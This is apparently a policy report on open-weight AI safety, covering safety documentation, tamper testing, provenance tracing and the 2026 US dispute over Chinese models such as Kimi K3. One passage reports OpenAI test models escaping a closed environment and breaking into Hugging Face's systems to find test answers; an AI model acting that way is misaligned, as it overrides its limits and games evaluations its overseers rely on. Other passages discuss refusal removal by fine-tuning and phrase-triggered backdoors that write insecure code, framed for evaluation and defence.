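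A filtering requirement would have to apply to whoever trains the model from scratch. Once that training is over, neither the original developer nor a company that fine-tunes the model can change what it first learned from. Officials would therefore have to tell developers before training begins what to remove. They could not safely publish the full details, because a precise list of dangerous documents would also show attackers what to read. For a similar reason, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out.

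Regulators would also have to decide what happens when a model does badly in testing. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose stricter release conditions for more capable models, and suggest that only verified users might get the weights in some high-stakes fields. They consider unlearning and tamper resistance flawed but too promising to dismiss. Their approach would let a regulator use test results without requiring an unbreakable safeguard. If outsiders could cheaply restore a dangerous ability, the regulator would treat the model as having it.

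## RAND's review of 37 model families and what safety documentation should contain

An official who wants to know how dangerous an open model is usually starts with what its developer has published. In a review published by the research organisation RAND in May 2026, Paskov and colleagues examined how much testing developers had done on 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. A family is a set of related models, often the same design in several sizes.

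The researchers argue that developers mostly rely on evaluation practices designed for closed models, which do not account for the risks of publishing weights. They proposed "proportional evaluation" practices for open models and checked each family against four of them (PE1 to PE4). One of the 37 families met all four, and most met none. RAND's summary does not name that family or break the results down by practice, so readers cannot tell which tests developers skip most often.

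The count also weights every family equally, whether it has a few hundred users or millions. Failures among the most capable families would be much more worrying than failures among the weakest, but a single total doesn't show which families failed.

### From model cards to safety records

Developers usually publish their test results in a model card, a document that accompanies the model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) so that people could see what a model was for and how well it worked for different groups. For instance, a buyer of image-recognition software could check whether it made more mistakes with women's faces than with men's. The card described a finished product that people would use roughly as its developer intended.

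Cards now cover much more. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's final project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) calls them the main way developers disclose a model's abilities, limits, safety tests and safeguards. Cards suit open models less well, because each card describes one version of a model and people may soon be using thousands of altered versions.

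Transparency indices compare developers by how much they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led team started in 2023, scores companies on 100 points about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. A public score can embarrass a secretive company into publishing more. But the score measures disclosure rather than safety, so a developer can gain a point by publishing a weak test. Officials also can't tell from the total whether a company left out its electricity use or its biology results.

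### What the technical reports leave out

Stephen Casper, a co-author of the RAND review, also led a survey of which safeguards developers write about. Using Hugging Face download figures from October 2025, Casper and colleagues picked the ten most-downloaded organisations that had released a general-purpose model that year. They read the documentation for each organisation's most popular new model, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

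| Safeguard | Models whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace copies and altered versions | 0 of 10 |

Two of the six mentions of training data ran to three sentences at most. Some of the others concerned safety examples added late in training, which do not keep dangerous knowledge out of a model in the way that early filtering can. The researchers also examined image and video generators that people often use to make deepfakes. Only the developers of FLUX and Wan2.x mentioned choosing data for safety, and none of these generators' developers mentioned any of the other four safeguards.

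The only model with published tampering tests was gpt-oss. The survey can't establish whether gpt-oss was also the family that passed RAND's review, because the two studies covered different models and applied different criteria.

Casper and colleagues did not judge the quality of developers' documentation, and they warn against treating the table as a scorecard. The survey also did not cover the separate filters that several of the companies, including Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia, had published for deployers. Documentation practices can also change. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 documentation mentioned none of the five safeguards, but the company later co-wrote a framework that recommends most of them.

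### Untested, unpublished or unusable

When a model card has no result for an important test, the developer may not have run the test or may have kept the result private. A card can also contain a result that officials can't use. Each of these failures needs a different remedy.

A developer may never have tried to remove its own model's refusals because it lacks money, staff or a method it trusts. A disclosure rule would only make it write "not tested", but deployers and government laboratories would then know that they have to run the test themselves. With an open model, they can do so without the developer's help.

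Unpublished results are harder to detect from outside. Z.ai mentioned "safety evaluations" for GLM-5.3 but did not say whether it had tested retrained versions. Casper and colleagues stress that a test's absence from a technical report does not prove that the developer did nothing. An official can often find out by asking the developer whether it ran the test and, if so, asking to see the result in confidence. Until someone asks, nobody can tell how many of the 36 families that fell short in RAND's review were not given the tests and how many were tested without a public report.

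Published results can also be of little use. Two developers may both report that their safeguards survived 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning, but if one used far more examples in each step, an official can't rank the two models from their model cards. Casper and colleagues found no common standard for measuring such attacks.

Zhang identifies a related problem. Developers often leave unclear what kind of attacker they have in mind, so one company may be testing for a curious student and another for a well-funded laboratory. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker by six attributes before they start testing:

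- technical skill;
- existing knowledge of the subject, such as biology;
- organisation, from one person to a large group;
- equipment and other infrastructure;
- money;
- time.

Medical researchers similarly write down how they will analyse a trial before they see its results, which makes it harder to choose a flattering method afterwards. Zhang's proposed scheme is based on earlier research into terrorism, biosecurity and cyberattacks, and its value will depend on whether developers can agree on the levels within each attribute. But an official could use even a rough description to see which threats a test did not cover.

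### A worked safety record

The record below is for Tern-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters from a company called Saltmarsh. The model, the company and all the figures are invented.

| Entry | What Saltmarsh publishes | Who needs it, and for what decision |
|---|---|---|
| Version and licence | Version 1.2, with a digital fingerprint for each file and the settings used in testing. Apache 2.0 licence | Deployers, to check that they have the tested version and may use it. Regulators, to decide which exemptions apply |
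| Tests before and after tampering | 200 questions about faulty laboratory procedures: 4% correct as released, 41% without refusals, 46% after further training in biology. Experts score 55% | Saltmarsh, to decide whether to publish the weights. Government evaluators, to decide whether to run their own tests |
| Comparison models | Best earlier open model: 31% as released, 44% after the same tampering. Best closed model with its safeguards off: 61% | Regulators and legislators, to judge how much risk the release adds |
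| Filtering | Removed 1.4% of documents, mostly on virology, before training began. Removed nothing on hacking | Evaluators, to choose which attacks to try. Biology companies, to decide whether the model knows enough for their work |
| Known limits | No safety tests outside English and French, and none with web search | Deployers, to decide whether to test further or choose another model |
| Advice to deployers | Filter both questions and answers. Repeat the safety tests after any fine-tuning | Deployers, to plan and budget for safeguards before launch |
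| Contact for incidents | A monitored address, with a reply within two working days | Deployers, hosts and researchers, to decide where to report a problem. Saltmarsh, to decide whether to warn other users |
| Changes by modifiers | A software company fine-tuned version 1.2 on 20,000 clinical notes. Refusals on the laboratory test fell from 92% to 71% | Hospitals, to decide whether to use the altered model and what safeguards to add |

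The exact version and settings matter because models with the same name can behave differently. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which the evaluation company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b through the same mathematics exam 32 times at each of several hosting companies, and the scores varied surprisingly widely between hosts. If a host's software or settings can change a model's mathematics results, they may also change its safety results, so a deployer should check whether its host's set-up matches the one in the record.

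As released, Tern scores 4 per cent on the laboratory test because it refuses 92 per cent of the questions. The second and third scores show what it can do once someone has removed the refusals and trained it further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats malicious fine-tuning as an essential part of worst-case testing for open models.

For these scores to be useful, Saltmarsh also has to describe the attack. Its imagined attacker is a skilled programmer with a biology degree who has two colleagues, rented computers, $50,000 and six months. The further training uses 4 billion tokens and takes about 540 hours on one high-end chip, which costs roughly $1,350 at $2.50 an hour. That is a small part of the budget, so an evaluator could reasonably ask why Saltmarsh stopped there.

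As released, Tern appears far safer than the best earlier open model, scoring 4 per cent against 31. After the same tampering, Tern scores 46 per cent and the earlier model 44, a gap that could easily be due to chance with only 200 questions. A regulator would conclude that Tern's refusals offer little protection against this attacker, but also that its release adds little to what the earlier model already makes possible. Saltmarsh had to tamper with both models to show this, which OpenAI could not do for every rival of gpt-oss.

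The filtering entry should include how much data the developer removed and at what stage, since outsiders need both details to work out why filtering succeeds in one model and fails in another. A vaccine company would also learn from the entry that Tern probably knows too little virology for the company's work.

An honest entry on limits can be the most informative part of a record, though developers may be reluctant to write one. When Anthropic released its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out the model helping moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang quotes this alongside testimony by David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by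 Z.ai and Concordia AI, proposes another entry of this kind, in which developers would disclose whether a model reasons at length before it answers, whether anyone monitors that reasoning or only the final answer, and what risks the monitoring misses.

Saltmarsh can't see how people use Tern, so it depends on deployers, hosts and researchers to report problems to its incident contact. It can then publish a warning and a corrected version. The reports may also help other companies because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, attackers may use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

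People will use the contact only if reporting is safe. According to Casper and colleagues, some major developers of open models do not consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and some have terms that discourage testing their safeguards. Saltmarsh should therefore add a promise not to sue researchers who test the model responsibly and report what they find.

### Tracing altered copies

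The last entry in the record depends on people outside Saltmarsh. The company that fine-tuned Tern on clinical notes did not intend to weaken its refusals, but ordinary fine-tuning can do this by accident. Without the entry, a hospital would have no reason to think that the altered model was less cautious than the original. Z.ai and Concordia AI argue that modifiers, hosts and deployers each need their own safety procedures, because the developer's procedures do not come with the weights. People who upload altered models also do not reliably carry over the original licence's restrictions on use.

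Someone who removes safeguards on purpose is unlikely to record the change and may hide which model they started with. Researchers have developed several methods for establishing a model's provenance, meaning where it came from and how people have changed it:

- **Watermarks:** The developer hides a pattern in the weights, or trains the model to respond in an unusual way to a secret prompt. Fine-tuning, compressing or merging the model can make many watermarks undetectable.
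- **Heritage tests:** Researchers compare the weights of two models to judge whether one descends from the other. Current methods have trouble with merged models, which have several parents, and with models trained on the output of a differently designed one.
- **Proof of training:** A developer uses cryptography to prove how it trained a model, for instance that it left out certain data. The calculations are still far too expensive for models with billions of parameters.

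The number of models is another obstacle. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an analysis of Hugging Face up to August 2025, covered 851,000 models with 2.2 billion downloads. Comparing every pair would take about 362 billion comparisons. If everyone who uploaded a model had to name its parent, the platform could check each model against that parent first, which would take at most one comparison for most models. It could then limit broader searches to models with no named parent and those that failed the check.

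Even a check that wrongly flagged only one in every 1,000 honest uploads would make about 850 mistakes across the 851,000 models. A platform should ask the uploader for an explanation before it removes anything.

Tracing a model can show that a tool seized from a fraud ring came from Tern 1.2, though it does not stop anyone from using the model. That finding would help investigators estimate how much harm the release had added, and Saltmarsh would learn which safeguards had failed.

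### Cost, secrecy, box-ticking and age

A full record would be a heavy burden for a small research group. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, argue that evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the article, summarises it in *Science Policy Forum Paper*, which lists computing power, development work and disruption to a company's systems among the burdens. By this standard, a regulator should not require even an easy test if it reveals nothing useful, but could require a demanding one if it provides important information that the regulator can't get more easily.

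Z.ai and Concordia AI recommend scaling safety work to a model's abilities. An open model that surpasses the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that equals them would go through standard tests, and one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. Under this scheme, the documentation for a small research model might need little more than its version, licence, known limits and a contact address.

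Scaling duties to a model's ability is fairer than scaling them to the company's size, because a small company can train a very capable model. But general ability is a poor guide to some harms. If regulators looked only at general ability, the image generators that people use to make abuse material would face the lightest duties. Regulators would do better to set duties separately for each type of harm. They also need a cheap first test to decide which models require the expensive ones, since nobody can know a model's abilities before testing it. If the first test raises concerns about a small developer's model, a government laboratory could run the remaining tests at public expense.

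A second objection is that a detailed record could help attackers. Saltmarsh's readers need to know that tampering raised Tern's score from 4 to 46 per cent, but they do not need the training data used for the tampering, the retrained weights or a list of the virology papers that Saltmarsh removed. The company can put these in a confidential annex for government evaluators or approved reviewers, much as the EU's documentation form separates what regulators see from what other companies see.

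A company can use a confidential annex to hide embarrassing results as well as dangerous ones. METR had to remove a passage about OpenAI's criteria from its public account of the gpt-oss review, although nothing suggests that the passage would have helped an attacker. A public record should therefore list the subjects the annex covers, who decided what to withhold, who has read the annex and what those readers concluded. Reviewers who disagree with the company need the right to say so in public, even if they can't give every reason.

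Box-ticking is harder to prevent. If regulators turned RAND's four practices into a checklist, a developer could run the weakest version of each test and claim to have met all four. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tampering tests may similarly encourage developers to add superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations but fail against real attackers. Requiring more documentation would not solve this, because developers could still submit poor evidence for each item.

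Open models have an advantage here, because outsiders can repeat the tests. A regulator could pick one result from each record at random and pay a laboratory to reproduce it, without asking the developer for access. Developers would have a reason to report every result honestly, because they would not know which one the regulator would choose. Developers can also publish the recommendations they rejected, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

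Finally, parts of a record go out of date, some much faster than others. What Saltmarsh filtered out of version 1.2 will never change, but the comparison with other models may be misleading within months. Epoch AI measured a four-month lag between open and closed models, which is a gap in ability about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The tampering results can also go out of date if someone finds a better way to retrain the same weights.

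Saltmarsh should date each entry and give the comparison an expiry date, perhaps six months after release. Z.ai and Concordia AI recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the training data, later training methods, design, tools or form of release. This covers new versions but not new attacks on old ones, so developers also need to review their most widely used models at fixed intervals. If a developer goes out of business, a hosting platform or public laboratory could take over the record. Many users will have only the copy they downloaded with the weights, so that copy should include the address of the current version of the record.

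## Kimi K3 and the 2026 dispute over restricting Chinese open models

Officials can press a domestic developer for a better safety record, but they have little influence over a foreign one. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced an open model, Kimi K3, that came close to the best American closed models, and US officials began to talk about sanctions and restrictions. Within days companies and officials were arguing over a "ban". Some meant a ban on open weights in general, and others meant a ban on American companies using Chinese models.

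### From the announcement to the House report

Alibaba-backed Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights on 27 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 23 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Gordon's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported Moonshot's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model. Artificial Analysis later scored K3 on its index at about three points below the strongest closed model, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*.

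On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," meaning that the company had trained K3 on Fable's outputs. He also alleged that Moonshot had gained access to export-restricted Nvidia chips through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that Chinese companies whose distillation amounted to theft could face sanctions or be added to the Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply controlled goods to the foreign organisations on this Commerce Department list.

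A Moonshot executive, Huang Zhenxin, had denied distillation the day before and credited K3's gains to its design. The Chinese embassy called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded". K3 followed Fable 5 so quickly that some AI researchers doubted Moonshot had had enough time to copy it on the alleged scale. Fable 5 was also unavailable to everyone for part of that time. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreigner access. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the model off worldwide. Outsiders can't settle the dispute by examining K3's weights, and the two companies hold most of what would be the best evidence: access logs, payment records and training data.

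Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump on 22 July to oppose a ban on Chinese open models. Two days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a letter defending open weights from 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI soon signed, and the letter had 77 signers by 28 July. Lawfare later counted more than 230 besides Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights.

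Congress had started looking at Chinese open models before K3. In April the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened an investigation into American companies that used them, and on 20 November they published their report. Their main comparison is with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). American carriers bought Huawei's cheap equipment despite early warnings, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it and similar equipment.

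The investigation examined three companies. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including in an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash routes some internal tasks through Kimi. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

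### What is in force

No federal rule appears to stop private American companies from downloading K3 or other Chinese open models, changing them or building them into products.

The firmest restriction applies to government agencies and names a different developer, DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security order requiring federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. The order also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology. Agencies can request exceptions, and national security systems are exempt. The department dated the order 24 July, the same day as the industry letter, but did not publish it until 20 October.

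China's commerce ministry objected at once. Xinhua, the state news agency, described the order as covering AI from "Chinese companies" (*China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026), which is much broader than an order against DeepSeek.

In October, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies over trade secrets that an engineer had taken from Google (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex*, 2026). The case was unrelated to K3. As of mid-October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

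Other measures are only proposals. In November, officials were discussing whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (Reuters, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The House chairmen's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and building an American alternative (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

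### Four concerns behind one word

People who wanted restrictions had at least four different concerns, and a measure that deals with one may do nothing about another. The last column of the table covers a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models, which officials were reportedly discussing in July.

| Concern | What might go wrong | Would a ban on business use help? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of weights | Criminals or hostile states use the model for cyberattacks or weapons | Hardly, because they would ignore it |
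| Hidden flaws | The model contains a backdoor, insecure habits or political bias | Yes, for businesses that obey it |
| Intellectual property | The developer copied an American model without permission | A little, by reducing the copy's popularity |
| National rivalry | China gains military or economic power, or leverage over companies that depend on its models | Partly, by limiting dependence in the United States |

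The chairmen's best example of misuse is a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. They cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. To show marginal risk, investigators would also need to know what the attacker could have done with other tools. A rule against Airbnb using Qwen would not have prevented these break-ins.

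The chairmen also warn that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" American ones in cybersecurity. They point out that GLM-5.3, from Z.ai (which they call Zhipu), matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview in building cyberattacks after five months. Public access to that ability is important, but AISI had already measured delays of about five months for earlier models. The evidence better supports their concern about open models' current abilities than their suggestion that the gap has suddenly closed.

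Concern about hidden flaws is often confused with concern about data. A file of weights cannot send customer records to China by itself, and Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers. But a developer could train a model to write insecure code when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and the model would do this on any server. If the phrase appeared in one prompt in a million, an evaluator who ran 10,000 random tests would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. The chairmen found that Chinese models' security properties can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss. This is a reason to look harder, but it doesn't show that K3 or Qwen has such a flaw, and an American model could have one too.

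The intellectual property dispute is about how Moonshot trained K3, so it would be the same if Moonshot had kept the weights private. Distillation is a standard technique that developers often use on their own models or with permission, so the legal question is whether Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms or the law to get Fable's outputs. If it did, officials could act against Moonshot without deciding whether open weights are dangerous.

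The chairmen see rivalry mainly as a matter of dependence. They argue that China supports open models so that foreign companies will rely on them, and that developers have now begun to charge. K3's licence, for example, requires a separate agreement from high-revenue companies that want to sell access to the model. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) likewise treats open AI as part of China's industrial strategy. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that dependence gives the Chinese government leverage even when Beijing does not use it.

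The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. A company that has downloaded K3 can keep running it whatever Moonshot or Beijing later decides, so it depends on China only for new versions. Replacing a model also requires no new equipment, although the chairmen think it can take months. They are right that a model is harder to find than a radio on a tower, because other companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into their own products.

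### The letter's argument

The full letter, with a later list of signers, is in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It never mentions China, although the prospect of restrictions on Chinese models prompted it. The signers defend open weights in general:

1. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one or paying high prices for every task.
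2. Competition between many developers lowers prices and spreads the benefits of AI.
3. Customers keep control of their data and avoid being tied to one supplier.
4. Open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and altered versions are hard to trace.
5. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. Openness also lets more people find and repair flaws, while closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see.
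6. Governments should therefore avoid "premature restrictions", pay for shared computing and testing tools, and deal with unlawful copying through targeted laws.

The first three points are well supported, and Amodei accepts most of them. The argument depends most on the fifth, which is meant to show that the risks in the fourth do not justify restrictions. It establishes that defenders benefit from open models, but not that they benefit more than attackers do.

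An incident that week gave the signers a good example. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models refused to process the evidence. The case shows that developers of closed models can lose control of them and that a defender may need a model nobody else can restrict. But this is only one case, and the defender had unusual expertise in AI.

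The signers also do not say when a restriction would stop being premature. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which would mean waiting for harm to occur. For models with published weights, this is the evidence dilemma NTIA faced in 2024, and the letter does not resolve it.

### Anthropic's argument

Amodei begins his reply, which Anthropic published under his name, by denying that the company ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He calls those without dangerous abilities "a public good". His argument then runs as follows:

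1. The greatest danger is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States and uses it for conquest or repression. Whether it publishes the weights makes no difference, and the worst model might be a secret one.
2. A second danger is that people use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves behave badly. Open models may be riskier here, whatever country they come from, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them.
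3. A ban on American businesses using them would address neither danger, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.
4. Governments should instead keep advanced chips from China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

The third step is convincing for the dangers Amodei lists. But he does not discuss the chairmen's main concern, dependence on Chinese suppliers, which a ban on business use would reduce.

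The first measure depends on Amodei's claim that China cannot build stronger models than the United States without American chips. If he is right, chip controls would slow future models, but they could do nothing about K3. He admits that the testing measure needs China's agreement, because otherwise a Chinese company could publish an untested model for Americans to download. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China would also suffer from an attack.

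Despite their public quarrel, Amodei and the signers both want targeted action against unlawful distillation, and both accept that developers cannot recall published weights. They disagree about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Amodei cites biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The signers cite cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes repair a flaw in hours. Each side could be right about the field they cite, which is a reason to set policy separately for each kind of danger.

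The suspicion that Amodei's proposals would restrict open models is also partly right. Like SB 1047's rules on release, a mandatory test would be harder on open models, because users can remove any safeguard that a developer adds to pass it. A strict enough test could therefore stop the most capable open releases without a ban. Amodei says that testing should determine whether open models are riskier, and he cites new training methods that might make them safer. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June, provides only for voluntary tests. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes a ban but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else.

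### Commercial interests

Nearly everyone in the dispute stood to gain or lose money.

| Party | Position in July | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Led the letter | Sells the chips on which customers run open models |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Signed | Rent out computers on which customers run open models |
| Meta and Mistral | Signed | Publish open models of their own |
| Start-ups and their investors | Opposed a ban | Want cheap models to build on |
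| OpenAI and Google | Signed after the first day's list | Earn mainly from closed models but also publish open ones |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Sells access to closed models and was preparing a share sale |
| Moonshot | Denied copying | Sells access to K3 and charges some companies that resell it |

Some of these interests are less obvious. DoorDash signed the letter while the House committees were investigating its use of Kimi. SpaceX, which bought Anysphere, also signed. Amazon took the opposite side from Anthropic, although State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) calls it Anthropic's largest investor. OpenAI's position is unclear. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as united against supporters of open models. The same article cites critics, including Trump's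 adviser David Sacks, who warn of regulatory capture.

Amodei writes that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this was never his goal. His proposals on chips and distillation would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so there is good reason to ask for evidence of distillation that outsiders can check, though this doesn't make the national security argument wrong. The signers' safety claims need the same scrutiny, since many signers would lose business if open models became harder to get.

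### Can restrictions work once the weights are public?

Kimi K3's Chinese developer released the model's weights on 27 July, 11 days after announcing it. The US government had no legal power to stop the release, and any restriction since then has had to apply to people other than the developer.

Restrictions on K3 would be easiest to start at a hosting platform. The US government could probably make Hugging Face, an American company, remove the model. This would inconvenience casual users and stop many businesses from using it. But China already blocks Hugging Face, so Chinese users get their models elsewhere, and a determined American could too. Removal would also be a large intervention, because Chinese companies' models account for 41 per cent of downloads from the site, according to The Wire China.

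Cloud companies are a better point of control for very large models. K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about 20 chips just to hold the weights. Few people own that many, so most would have to rent them. Lawfare reports talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such a rule could cut off most lawful use of K3 in the United States, but it would work less well for small models that run on a laptop, including those trained on K3's outputs. It would also not affect cloud companies abroad. Cloud companies would have to inspect what their customers run to enforce the rule against those who rent bare machines and install K3 themselves.

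Procurement rules are easier to enforce because the government, as the customer, can refuse to buy, but officials still have to know which models are inside the products they use. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, points out that other companies' uses of DeepSeek are hard to track. In September Reuters found that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. The House chairmen recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. A supplier could then tell its customers that it had built on Kimi, provided it knew where its own model came from.

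Export controls are poorly suited to restricting a Chinese model because they govern what leaves the United States. An Entity List designation would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American chips, but it would not in itself forbid an American from downloading K3. Z.ai was already on the Entity List when it published GLM-5.3. Sanctions could forbid payments and other dealings with Moonshot, but that matters less when users pay nothing.

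Controlling American open models would be no easier. The forum post *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that a January 2025 rule restricted exports of some closed models' weights but excluded published weights. An article in Just Security argues that developers could comply with export controls only by checking each customer's identity, which would end open access, and that people inside the country could still misuse the models. Another Just Security article warns that shutting down American open models would lead the rest of the world to adopt Chinese ones. In June, one letter from the Commerce Department was enough to make a closed Anthropic model unavailable worldwide, which no letter could do to an open model like K3.

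Restrictions might also lead people to use models covertly. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an unrelated paper with the same title, argues that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled chips. There is good evidence of smuggling. US prosecutors broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. The evidence for covert use of models is weaker. Gomes cites a survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. But those employees were breaking company rules, and a federal law with penalties might deter more of them. The survey also did not measure how many people obeyed.

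Displacement also matters more for some concerns than for others. A ban meant to reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese models can succeed even if some hobbyists ignore it, but a ban meant to stop a biological attack fails if one capable attacker ignores it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly says of Anthropic's proposals that limits on access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated actors.

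The chairmen's recommendation to build an American alternative avoids most of these enforcement problems, and many of the letter's signers would support it. Companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and good enough, so many would switch to a comparable American model without a ban. This would reduce dependence on Chinese models and concern about backdoors in them. It would not prevent misuse, and a more capable American open model could make misuse worse.

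### China's own balance between openness and security

Chinese officials also have to weigh the benefits of open models against the risks. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a promise that open releases would continue. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and that Chinese regulations require "equal emphasis on development and security". He concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

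The Chinese government could stop a company from publishing weights, so it presumably considered K3's risks acceptable. Webster suggests several reasons why it allows open releases. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and skilled staff, and they spread Chinese technology abroad. They also suit companies that lack the chips to serve many customers themselves. He doubts that fear of political dissent will lead the government to change this policy, because it already monitors online platforms closely and running the largest models takes expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change it. A joint US and British assessment in July found that the leading Chinese models were still well behind in offensive cyber ability, but GLM-5.3 appeared a month later.

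The House chairmen write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such restrictions would remove some of the risks they describe, but would also confirm their warning that companies should not depend on a supplier Beijing controls.

Chinese developers' disclosures give foreign officials some useful information, but they are uneven. Z.ai and Moonshot explained some of their safety decisions for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, while DeepSeek did not mention any testing after tampering in its documentation for R1. If American officials treat all Chinese models alike, developers get no credit for better practices and have less reason to adopt them.

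### The case for a joint working group

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper proposed in The Wire China that the United States and China set up a technical working group on open models. The group would include policy and technical experts, take advice from leading developers, and meet regularly to compare concerns and methods. It could later draft shared standards for high-risk models.

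Their main argument is that open models are unusually easy to verify. If a Chinese laboratory reports that K3 cannot do something dangerous, an American laboratory can download the weights and check, so neither side has to trust the other or open its data centres. Both governments also want open models to succeed, and a serious incident could turn the public in both countries against them.

In 2025 China's internet regulator urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a Chinese think tank with government ties tested 15 of the country's open coding models for misuse and other risks. CAISI also tests Chinese models, so the US and China already have methods they could compare.

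Verification has limits, however. Anyone can check a model after its release, but by then it is too late to hold back the weights. Testing before release would require a developer to give unpublished weights to a foreign government or trust its own government to report honestly. Examining the weights also can't establish whether a company used smuggled chips, and provides at best uncertain evidence of distillation, so a working group could not settle the accusations against Moonshot.

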